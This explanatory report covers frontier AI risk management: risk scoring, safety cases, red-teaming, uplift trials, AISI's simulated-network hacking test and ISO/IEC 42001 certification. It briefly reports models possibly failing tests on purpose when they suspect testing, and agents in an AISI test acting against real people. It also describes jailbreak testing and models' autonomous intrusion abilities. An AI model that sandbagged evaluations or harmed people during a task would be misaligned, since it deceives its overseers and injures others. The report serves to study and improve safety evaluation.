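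A better grid would make each step in severity or likelihood a factor of ten and set no upper limit on severity. A million deaths is six steps above one death, and a chance of 1 in 10,000 is four steps below certainty. The pandemic therefore scores two steps above one certain death, or 100 expected deaths, compared with about one for the medical error. The refund advice causes no deaths, so it would need a separate scale for money. An organization could also require senior staff to review any harm above a certain severity, however unlikely it seems.

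The 1 in 10,000 probability is still a guess. If experts could narrow it only to between 1 in a million and 1 in 100, the expected deaths would range from 1 to 10,000 a year, and the harm could rank almost anywhere. Real estimates are vague too. Anthropic's August figures for unprecedented weapons differ by a factor of 400 from lowest to highest. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single score can hide such uncertainty by looking more precise than it is.

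The result also depends on how the organization divides its list. If it entered ten pathogens separately, each with a chance of 1 in 100,000, every entry would drop a step although the total danger was the same. Ziosi and colleagues note that a frontier risk may consist of many interacting scenarios with no dominant one, which makes this problem hard to avoid. The chances in the grid also depend on how the developer responds to them, because some attackers will try another route if the developer blocks one.

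A ranking also doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable. In older industries, regulators decide that. Ziosi and colleagues report that in British nuclear power, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Frontier developers have no such figures to meet. Ziosi and colleagues criticize these developers' capability thresholds because they capture whether harm is possible but often leave out how likely it is.

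### Risk models and shifting baselines

A frontier assessment usually starts with a threat model, which is built around an attacker instead of the system's intended use. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the term has changed its meaning. In cybersecurity, it covers threats to a system, such as a thief trying to get into a database, while in frontier AI it often covers threats from the system to everyone else.

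Risk modeling breaks an attack into steps. Nuclear engineers have long analyzed accidents in a similar way, using fault trees, which trace an accident back to its causes, and event trees, which follow an initial failure forward to its possible results. In a ransomware attack on small businesses, for example, the attackers have to collect email addresses, write the malicious software and send convincing messages. An AI model that reduces the time or skill needed at each step could make attacks more frequent and more successful.

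Ziosi and colleagues describe a method by Murray and co-authors for quantifying the risk of such a plan. The researchers choose representative scenarios, divide each into steps and estimate what would happen without AI. They then use test results and other indicators to estimate how AI changes each step, and combine the steps into an overall figure. They have applied the method to nine kinds of cyber risk. Cybersecurity suits the method relatively well because attacks are frequent and leave records. For a rare event such as an engineered pandemic, modelers would have to rely much more on expert judgment.

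The estimate without AI matters because many developers report only marginal risk, the risk that a new model adds to some baseline, and they choose different baselines. Some compare the model with a world without it, while others compare it with their own previous model or a competitor's. Suppose each new model raises the chance of a disaster by 10% over the one before. Every developer can truthfully report a small increase, yet after eight models the chance has more than doubled. An impact assessment of the whole product, such as Canada's, avoids this problem because the official scores the system itself, not its difference from the last one.

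### Paired indicators and safety cases

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to connect test scores to an acceptable level of risk. The developer first sets a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. It then chooses a key risk indicator to measure the danger and a key control indicator to measure the protection. If the danger reaches a set threshold, the protection must reach a matching threshold, or development stops.

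Campos and colleagues give a hypothetical example for cyberattacks. The company's tolerance is less than a 1% chance per year of $500 million in damage. The risk indicator is a score of 60% on Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks, and the control indicator is level 3 on a scale of how hard the model is to steal. A model that scored 45% would not trigger the security requirement. If the next model scored 63% while the company's security was still at level 2, the company would have to pause development until it reached level 3. Setting any two of the tolerance, the test score and the security level determines the third, so a company that wanted to lower its tolerance to 0.1% would have to require better security or act at a lower score.

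Security against theft doesn't stop a paying customer from tricking the model into helping with an attack. For this risk, Campos and colleagues suggest other control indicators, such as the number of conversations per month that involve a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the safeguards).

The hardest part is justifying the 60%. Campos and colleagues would derive such numbers from risk models and expert surveys. Experts might estimate, for example, which hacking task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's odds of getting malicious software into a large company by 10 percentage points. Campos and colleagues concede that making these links remains difficult with current methods, so a developer could have both indicators and no good evidence that using them keeps the risk below 1%. This would still be better than the present situation, in which developers accept some level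 of risk through their choice of safeguards and outsiders cannot tell what that level is. Stelling and colleagues later used the same indicators to score companies' frameworks.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. For example, a developer might argue that its model cannot meaningfully help with serious cyberattacks. It would have to show that its scenarios cover the main routes to harm, that its tests represent the difficult steps, and that the model failed those tests even when testers used good methods to draw out its capabilities. A critic can challenge any of these claims, and if one fails, the conclusion is no longer supported. Gaps in knowledge therefore count against the developer, whereas on the Canadian form they keep the score down.

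Once a model can do a dangerous task, its developer can no longer argue that it is safe because it lacks the ability. The developer then has to show that the model will not cause harm even though it could, which is much harder. Campos and colleagues reported that, as of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated a method that could give high assurance of this for language models.

### What the older forms still offer

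Assessing risks early is the easiest practice to carry over. Canadian departments complete their questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production, and they must consult lawyers before development starts. Campos and colleagues want developers to do most of their risk work before the final training run. Strong protection against theft takes a long time to build, and staff are under less pressure to compromise when the release date is far away. It could also be dangerous if a model escaped control during training. A developer can prepare its scenarios, risk tolerance and indicators in advance, leaving mainly the tests and open-ended red-teaming for later. In practice, however, Ziosi and colleagues find that frontier developers rely mostly on evaluations of a model's abilities, which can't be completed until there is a model to test.

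Consultation is harder to transfer, because everyone is affected and few people know much about pathogens. A public meeting will not produce a good estimate of the chance of an engineered pandemic, but developers have no special claim to decide how much of that risk to accept, because that is not a technical question. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the risk tolerance through a democratic process, and developers should consult the public until they do. Developers could also consult the people who would have to deal with an attack, such as hospital managers and public health officials. Ziosi and colleagues find that many frameworks recommend involving affected people, but organizations still make little use of methods for doing so. The employment insurance project suggests that this problem is not limited to frontier AI.

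The older assessments also consider the setting in which people will use a system. Ziosi and colleagues criticize frontier companies for focusing on what models can do and tend to do, while examining less systematically who has access and what tools they can connect. They add that capability thresholds are poorly suited to harms such as violations of fundamental rights, which can't be identified from a model's performance alone. For those harms, the EU's questions about affected groups and complaints still work better, even when the system runs on a frontier model.

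The requirement to give written reasons also transfers well. Campos and colleagues would let a developer leave out a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply, and if the developer records why. The developer would also keep a register listing each risk's owner, its level before and after safeguards, and a plan for it. They criticize companies' frameworks for departing from normal risk management without clear justification. But requiring a reason does not guarantee a good one, as the pasted paragraph in the employment insurance form shows. Somebody has to read the reasons and be free to object. Campos and colleagues recommend giving this role to a chief risk officer who challenges senior managers' decisions but does not make them.

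## Does red-teaming for bias and harmful content prepare a developer to test dangerous capabilities?

Risk models and safety cases depend on tests of what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. When developers began to need such tests for frontier risks, many already had red teams that tried to get offensive or biased answers out of chatbots. Those teams were well prepared to test safeguards, because their existing techniques still work there, but less prepared to measure dangerous capabilities. A tester looking for harmful content can stop at the first bad answer, but someone measuring a capability has to work out how much the answers would help an attacker, and the hardest part is showing that they would not help.

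### Four activities with one name

Developers use the word "red-teaming" for at least four kinds of work.

| Activity | Question | Testers | Access they need | What counts as a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security testing | Can an attacker break into the system or steal from it? | Security specialists | The whole product, including its network and connected tools | A list of flaws to fix |
| Search for harmful output | Does the model give offensive, biased or false answers? | Staff, contractors and members of the public | The product as customers use it | Examples of bad answers, or how often they occur |
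| Safeguard testing | Can someone get dangerous help despite the safeguards? | Jailbreak specialists, with experts to judge the answers | The model with its safeguards on | Working jailbreaks, the time it took to find them, or the share of requests refused |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | How much could the model help if nothing held it back? | Experts in the field, engineers and sometimes novices | A version without refusals or filters | A score to compare with what people manage alone |

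Practitioners describe red-teaming in different ways. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), one described simulating hackers to find network flaws, and another compared red-teamers to content moderators. Majumdar and colleagues find no consensus on the scope, structure or criteria of AI red-teaming. These differences affect who should do the work. *Reality Check* (2025) describes exercises in which members of the public attack a system to complement experts' work. Most people can recognize an insulting answer, but few could tell whether a plan for growing a pathogen would work.

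According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), red-teamers usually aim for coverage, which means finding the whole range of harms a system could cause. This makes sense for a team with many small problems to find and fix. A dangerous-capability evaluation may instead take months of work on a single scenario.

Red-teamers do have one habit that frontier testing needs: they look for harms that nobody has listed yet. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) explains that safety benchmarks measure harms people already recognize. When a model gains a new ability, such as greater persuasiveness, Microsoft's red team explores how someone could misuse it and then builds tests for that misuse.

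However, the exploration often ends too early. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes exercises for stopping as soon as harmful content appears, so nobody learns whether a user could act on it. The reports also rarely include a comparison with what motivated people could achieve using a search engine. A red team might therefore log a page of virology advice as a severe finding even if the advice is wrong or already in a textbook.

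Safeguard testing is the frontier activity most similar to red-teaming for bias and harmful content. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, records how long its red-teamers need to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. The UK government reports that this time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold improvement. It also reports that every system AISI tested was still vulnerable to some bypass, so measuring the time is more useful than recording a pass or fail.

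Another measure is how often a model refuses. In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-6 Astra is also far better at hacking than its predecessor, so the higher refusal rate alone does not show that it is safer.

### From a threat to a threshold

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how members of the Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, measure dangerous capabilities. They begin with a threat model. For example, a developer might worry that someone with an undergraduate science degree could use its model to make a known pathogen. Experts would describe how such an attempt might go and where beginners usually fail. If they think laboratory skill is the main obstacle, testing the model's knowledge of virology won't reveal much about whether it could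 help someone succeed.

The developer then chooses a test. The option that takes the least effort is to compare the model's scores on general biology questions with those of an older model that the developer already considers safe. If the new model is clearly weaker, the developer can stop there. A more demanding test checks whether the model removes a particular obstacle, for instance by guiding a novice through a laboratory procedure. The most realistic option, which the Forum calls a threat simulation, is to have people attempt a harmless version of the main steps, some with the model and some without it.

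Whichever test it chooses, the developer also needs good elicitation. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that better tools alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on a set of hacking tests from 5% to 71%. The problem remains with current models. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the consultancy had the models try to break into a live network, only Claude Mythos finished. Adding a cheap piece of software then closed the gap. Anyone who had used the original ranking to decide which models needed strong safeguards would have missed some that did.

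A score also needs a baseline, which can be the score of human experts if the model takes the test alone. When the model assists people, the best evidence comes from an uplift trial, which randomly assigns people to work with or without the model and measures the difference in their performance, called the uplift.

Some trials compare two models instead. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design shows how quickly models are improving, but not how much either model helps compared with no AI.

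Finally, the developer compares the result with its capability threshold. This takes judgment, because the threshold describes something a person or model could do in the real world, while the test only gives a score on a substitute task. Two evaluations published in 2026, one in biology and one in cybersecurity, show that this judgment is much easier when the model succeeds.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

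Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran what was then the largest public uplift trial of its kind. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet without AI, and the 77 in the other could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. The staff who graded the work did not know which group it came from. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

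Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Too few people succeeded to tell whether the models helped. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

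Partial progress was more informative, with the AI group ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a model they chose after seeing the data. They estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, and conclude that the benefit was probably modest.

The participants also weren't very good at using the models. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The study was still a reasonable test of what an ordinary beginner would get from AI, since a real beginner would also prompt badly, but it was a weaker test of a beginner determined enough to practice. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

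In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and the think tank RAND, went back to the participants' chats and notebooks to find out whether people had failed because laboratory work is hard to learn from text or because the models gave bad advice (*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, 2026). One task began with a choice people could make entirely on a computer. The original study counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but according to their notebooks, only 29 went on to use a combination and a method that could have worked. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the original count.

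Bad advice therefore explains part of the result, though 41% is an upper estimate because some of the people who used the wrong combination might have failed anyway. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a developer could not safely cite the trial as evidence that a current model gives novices little help.

Uplift trials will often have this problem because they are slow. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models before the eight weeks were over, and Hong and colleagues published six months after the last session. Tests on a computer are easier to repeat with each new model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 10 novices from outside science and 47 with some scientific and programming background on written questions and computer tasks. Such a study can measure whether AI helps people plan and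 analyze, but not whether it helps them do laboratory work.

### A simulated company network

In December 2026, AISI published a cyber evaluation with a much clearer result. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for the model to find. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. Each model started with a connection to the network but no password, and its only instruction was to take control of the research division's computers.

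Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and one run took just over five hours and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

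The test conditions favored the attacker. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, notes that the network had automatic protection but no staff responding to intrusions, and that AISI had turned off one security feature for technical reasons. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Unlike most company networks, this one was small and had no cloud services. The models also ran with their cyber safeguards off. That is the right choice for measuring capability, but it means the result does not show what a member of the public could do with the models.

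A model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" cyber threshold in two ways. It can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Based on preliminary tests, OpenAI had already said it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the models do something close to the second, and AISI considers the results to support OpenAI's rating of both models. The lack of active defenders in the test leaves some doubt, but a developer that waited for a test to match the threshold perfectly would act too late.

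The evaluation gave little warning of the jump in ability, because GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and the next model succeeded every time. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the network to remain unbeaten for much longer. Barnett and Thiergart warned in 2024 that nothing guarantees a weaker version of a dangerous ability will appear first and leave time to prepare, though developers' plans often assume it will.

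Tests graded by difficulty can show more of a model's progress towards a dangerous capability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results from challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium and 17% of the hard, while GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. So the older model already had some of the relevant skill, which the all-or-nothing goal of Zero Energy could not reveal. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite", so the test still has room to measure improvement in the next model. However, both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels may not reflect what is difficult for an AI.

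### Three hundred failures

A hiring audit compares averages. If a tool recommends 30% of white applicants and 24% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.8, exactly at the limit of the four-fifths rule. With 1,000 applicants in each group, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in 400 audits, so the auditor can be fairly sure the gap is real.

Suppose a red team tries 300 times to get past a safeguard and never succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, the probability of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, the team can rule out success rates above about 1%, but not lower rates. A 1% rate would mean 10,000 successes in a million attempts. To rule out rates above one in a million, the team would need about three million failures in a row.

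Even if only 1% of attempts succeed, a persistent attacker would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 independent attempts. OpenAI's figure of 91.5% leaves 8.5% of jailbreak requests unrefused, and at that rate ten independent attempts would give a 59% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true chances could be higher, because attackers learn from their failures, or lower, because OpenAI monitors accounts and could stop someone after a few tries. The hiring audit doesn't have to account for repeated attempts, because applicants don't keep rewriting their applications until the tool makes a mistake.

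Successes are much more informative than failures. After 12 successes in 12 runs, AISI can be confident that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on Zero Energy is at least 78%. If the model had failed all 12 times, its true rate could still have been as high as 22%. A single success is enough to show that the model has the ability at all.

A deeper problem is that every failure may have the same cause. More attempts would not fix this, because the statistics cover only the setup the testers tried. The model may lack the skill, or the testers may have written poor prompts, given it the wrong tools or stopped too soon. Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything a model can do. They conclude that tests establish a minimum level of ability but never a maximum.

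A model may also fail on purpose because it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that some of the properties that would help testers catch this are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that some are weakening faster than they expected.

When testing for misuse, developers need only be better than attackers at drawing out a model's abilities; they don't have to find the limit of those abilities. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work in principle, because evaluators can have versions of the model that attackers lack. They doubt that current evaluations achieve it, especially against governments with large budgets and secret expertise. The advantage also disappears if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. Outperforming human attackers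 doesn't help with a model that acts against its developer's wishes, since the model might use abilities that no human found.

### What carried over and what developers had to build

Much of the red-teaming routine works for testing safeguards with few changes. A company that knows how to recruit outside testers can recruit jailbreak specialists. If it runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, it can include jailbreaks. It can also keep its process for sorting incoming reports and its severity scale, ranking a jailbreak that works on every dangerous topic above one that works on a single question. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* already described using threat modeling to decide which areas testers should cover. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a process that security teams have used for years: internal and external testing,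 fixes, and repeat tests to check that the model resists the jailbreaks found earlier.

The weaknesses of existing red-teaming also carry over. For example, Majumdar and colleagues note that most testing is still limited to English, but an attacker can write in any language.

The routine fits dangerous capabilities less well because it assumes that a finding is a flaw to fix. A company would want the skill that GPT-6.2 Astra used to break into Zero Energy in an AI that checks its defenses, so removing the skill would make the model less useful. The developer has to respond instead with stronger safeguards, narrower access or a delay. Those decisions belong to senior managers, not to an engineer sorting bug reports.

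Capability testing also needs people a content red team would not have. Hong and colleagues consulted specialists in virology, biosecurity and national security, partly about the risks of publishing the trial. Barnett and Thiergart point out that what the most capable governments can do is classified, so a team that wants to compare a model with a state attacker may need experts with security clearance.

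The test environment also matters more, because an agent that can hack may act on other people's systems, while an offensive answer stays on the tester's screen. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations in 2026 after agents in one test acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the changes it made before resuming most of its work: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring of each run, and a review of how it designs the tests. AISI had originally allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it, so limiting access makes the tests less realistic.

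Developers also have to produce a helpful-only version of the model that lacks the usual refusals. It is the most dangerous version a company has, and giving outsiders access to it carries a risk that sharing a hiring tool does not.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels of outside access. At AL1, evaluators send the model requests and read its answers, but have little information about how the model works. Charnock and colleagues think this may be enough for a minor update. AL2 adds some of the model's internal signals, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words, and much more information from the developer. It suits a release with a significant jump in ability. At AL3, evaluators can examine the model's inner workings in full and train it further, which suits cases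 where the release decision depends on the result. Further training can also help expose a model that is failing tests on purpose, though Barnett and Thiergart doubt it would work for skills no human could demonstrate.

Charnock and colleagues link the levels to the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what counts as appropriate. Developers have reason to hesitate because evaluators could leak trade secrets or misuse the helpful-only version, and supervising them takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries handle similar risks with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and a single staff contact for auditors. These measures seem adequate for AL1 and probably AL2. More caution is reasonable at AL3, where a leak could reveal how to defeat the safeguards.

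Giving outside evaluators more time may be the easiest improvement for developers to make. AISI and Apollo Research each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, 2026. Those four days were enough because the model succeeded, but if it had failed, AISI would have had little time to find out whether better tools or a longer run would have changed the result.

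## What does an ISO-style management system add, and what does it leave undecided?

A dangerous-capability evaluation makes a difference only if someone with authority has to respond to the result. A management system is meant to ensure this. A company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 names the people responsible for AI risk, records its assessments, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. Frontier developers need these routines too, and their own frameworks are often vague about them. But the standard doesn't limit how dangerous a model may be. Each company sets its own limit and can be certified even if that limit is very lax.

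### Five documents, one certificate

Discussions of AI risk management often refer to the five documents below. ISO/IEC 42001 is the only one an auditor can certify a company against, because it consists of requirements, while the others offer guidance.

| Document | Contents | Meaning of "risk" |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements for running an AI management system | The effect of uncertainty, good or bad |
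| ISO 31000 | General guidance on managing risk in any organization | The effect of uncertainty on objectives |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance on applying ISO 31000 to AI | As in ISO 31000 |
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | Guidance on including safety in other standards | The probability of harm combined with its severity |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary US guidance under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage | The probability of an event combined with its consequences, good or bad |

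These definitions lead to different lists of risks. ISO 31000 counts a delayed launch as a risk because it affects the company's objectives, while Guide 51 counts only harm. Guide 51's definition is better suited to risks such as a pathogen, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi et al.) relies mainly on it for this reason. A company seeking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may adopt Guide 51's definition but doesn't have to.

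### A model near a biological threshold

Suppose a company has trained a general-purpose model that scored just below the company's threshold for help with biological weapons. Its specialists disagree about whether someone with an undergraduate science degree could use the model to make a known pathogen. The launch is six weeks away, and the company wants its management system certified. The requirements for certification are in clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology* (2023).

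Clause 4 covers context and scope. The company must consider what its AI systems are for, determine its own role and identify who has a stake in those systems. It then chooses which of those parties' requirements to address. Climate change is the only global danger mentioned in the clause, and every company must at least consider it. The company also sets the boundaries of the management system. It could limit the scope to its business products, which would leave the new model outside until launch, even if the company's researchers were already using it.

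Under clause 5, top managers must adopt an AI policy, provide resources and assign responsibilities, including for reporting to them on how the management system performs. The biology team would know whom to tell about its results, and executives could not easily claim later that nobody was responsible. The company still decides who approves a launch, and the clause does not prevent it from choosing the head of sales.

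Clause 6, on planning, matters most here. It requires the company to set criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, assess each risk, and compare it with the criteria. The assessment must cover consequences for individuals and societies as well as for the company, and it draws on the standard's impact assessment. Repeated assessments should be able to give "consistent, valid and comparable results". This is hard to achieve with a biology test, because the score depends so much on how testers elicit the model's capabilities.

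The company then chooses its safeguards, such as a filter for dangerous biology questions and vetting for users who want fewer restrictions. It must compare its choices with the controls listed in Annex A, decide whether it needs others, and explain in a "statement of applicability" why it included or left out each one. A designated manager must approve the plan and accept the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, so an identifiable person is responsible for judging that risk acceptable. But the company decides how long the filter must withstand an attack and how sure it must be that the tests drew out the model's abilities.

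Clause 7 covers resources, competence, communication and records. ISO/IEC define competence as the ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results. Someone who grades a model's answers to virology questions must be able to recognize a wrong one, so an auditor could reasonably ask for evidence of the graders' training. The company still decides whether it needs one virologist or a dozen.

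Under clause 8, the company carries out the assessments and safeguards it planned under clause 6. The standard contains surprisingly little about the launch decision. NIST has published a crosswalk that matches items in its own framework to parts of a final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. One item in NIST's framework is a determination of whether development or deployment should proceed. The crosswalk matches that item only to guidance in Annex B, on subjects such as intended use and verification, and to nothing in clauses 4 to 10. A conforming company will presumably still hold a launch meeting, but the standard leaves the design of that meeting to the company.

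Clause 9 requires monitoring, internal audits and reviews by top management. The company may use its own staff for the audits, which should still be systematic and independent. Audits are good at establishing whether the company did what it planned. If it planned to run the biology filter on all traffic, an auditor can check the logs. It is harder to establish whether the plan was good enough, because the standard defines effectiveness by what the company planned to do and achieve. A company that planned and completed ten hours of red-teaming has carried out its plan, even if an attacker would have succeeded with one more hour.

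Clause 10 requires the company to correct nonconformities, remove their causes and keep improving. For pathogen risks, the company would have to learn from near misses, such as a reported jailbreak. The standard defines a nonconformity as the failure to fulfill a requirement, so if the company followed every step and someone still made a pathogen with the model's help, an auditor might find no nonconformity.

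### Could a company conform with a very lax limit?

As written, clause 6 requires a company to have criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, but it sets no maximum for acceptable risk. A company could meet this requirement by declaring that it will accept any risk of causing a pandemic below 10% a year. Over ten years, that would permit about a 65% chance of at least one pandemic (1 − 0.9^10). A note refers readers to two other standards for considerations on how much risk an organization is willing to take. NIST's framework is no stricter, since it requires that the remaining risk not exceed a tolerance that the organization sets itself.

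The company would face some constraints. A criterion that accepted every risk would fail, because it would not separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. The AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, so the company could not ignore any legal limit that applied. An auditor could also object to a risk estimate with no evidence behind it. And people may hesitate to sign a document that accepts a 10% annual chance of a pandemic, because a court might one day read it. But the standard doesn't require the company to publish its criteria, so public embarrassment is a weak safeguard.

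It is reasonable for the standard not to set one limit for everyone, because it applies to organizations of any size that provide or use AI, and a bakery with a chatbot doesn't need the same limit as a frontier developer. Where a regulator sets the limit, as Ziosi and colleagues note it does in American aviation, a management system can help a company stay within it. Without a regulator's limit for frontier AI, a certificate shows that a company has set its own limit and has a procedure for applying it, but doesn't show that the limit protects people.

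### What the certificates cover

A certificate means that an outside auditor examined a management system, within a stated scope, and found that it met the requirements. Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the bodies that issue these certificates. India's accreditation board, NABCB, examines such bodies using its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026). Among other things, a certification body must have a legally enforceable agreement with each client and keep responsibility for its own certification decisions. These rules make an audit more trustworthy, but the auditor still has to work within the scope and risk limit that the company chose.

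Several frontier developers and their partners have ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, mostly for products. On its page about the standard, Google lists Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app, and acknowledges that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". Manfra's (2024) announcement of the cloud certificate, *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*, mentions bias, fairness, transparency, privacy and security, which are mostly current risks. Microsoft's certificate covers Security Copilot and the models it offers through Azure AI Foundry, including OpenAI's. It applies to how Microsoft manages the models it hosts, not to how OpenAI trained its models or decided to release them.

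IBM's certificate comes closer to model development. Gauthier and Leist write in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that it covers the management system for IBM's open Granite language models. Granite is not at the frontier, but the certificate's scope shows that a developer can ask an auditor to look at a family of models instead of a finished product.

Anthropic lists an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in a help article about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its developer interface. The public entry, Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), is dated October 21, 2025. At that time, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were not running on contractors' traffic, a lapse that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. A management system ought to catch this kind of gap between a plan and what happened. Either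 contractors' traffic was outside the certified scope and the auditors had no reason to look for the gap, or it was inside and they or Anthropic's internal auditors missed the gap for about six months. The registry entry doesn't give the scope, so readers can't tell which.

The evidence conflicts on whether OpenAI has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July, lists other certificates for each product but has no column for this one. StackPosture's *OpenAI*, a page on a third-party tracking site, recorded an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in June, citing OpenAI's portal. OpenAI may therefore have a certificate that its product list leaves out.

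### Security certificates and stolen weights

Frontier developers also have older certificates for information security, which are relevant to the frontier risk that a state steals a model's weights. The state could then remove the safeguards and use the model however it liked. ISO/IEC 27001 is the management system standard for information security. SOC 2 is an auditor's report on a company's controls, and a Type 2 report covers how they worked over a period. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* offers an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and a SOC 2 report. The latest SOC 2 report covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy from July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026.

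These audits cover basics that matter for protecting model weights, such as who has access to a system and whether the company removes that access when someone leaves. A spy can use an account left open as easily as a criminal can. A developer without these basic controls would have little chance of stopping a state from stealing its weights.

However, passing the audits doesn't establish that a developer would keep them. All ten rows in OpenAI's July list are products or programs for customers, such as ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex. None is for stored weights, research computers or unreleased models. Some of the audited controls may protect those too, since the products run on the same models, but the list doesn't establish this.

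Neither ISO/IEC 27001 nor SOC 2 specifies how strong an attacker a company must be able to stop. A company can reasonably design its controls around criminals who want customer data, and pass its audit. A state trying to steal model weights might spend a year on the theft, recruit an employee or use software flaws that nobody else knows about. To show that it could resist such an attacker, a developer would have to specify the attacker's resources and then have a capable team try to take the weights. The developer could record the result on the security scale that Campos and colleagues use, but a SOC 2 report doesn't translate into a level on that scale.

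Audits also lag behind changes in attackers' abilities. OpenAI's audited period ended five months before AISI published its Zero Energy results. Controls that worked well until June may be much less adequate against a thief with a model like GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Standards and frameworks, stage by stage

A management system needs a method for judging risks, and ISO/IEC 42001 lets the company choose one, such as an established standard or its own frontier safety framework. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with risk management standards, mainly ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51. It sets ISO/IEC 42001 aside because risk management is only one part of what that standard governs.

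| Stage | Standards are stronger on | Frameworks are stronger on |
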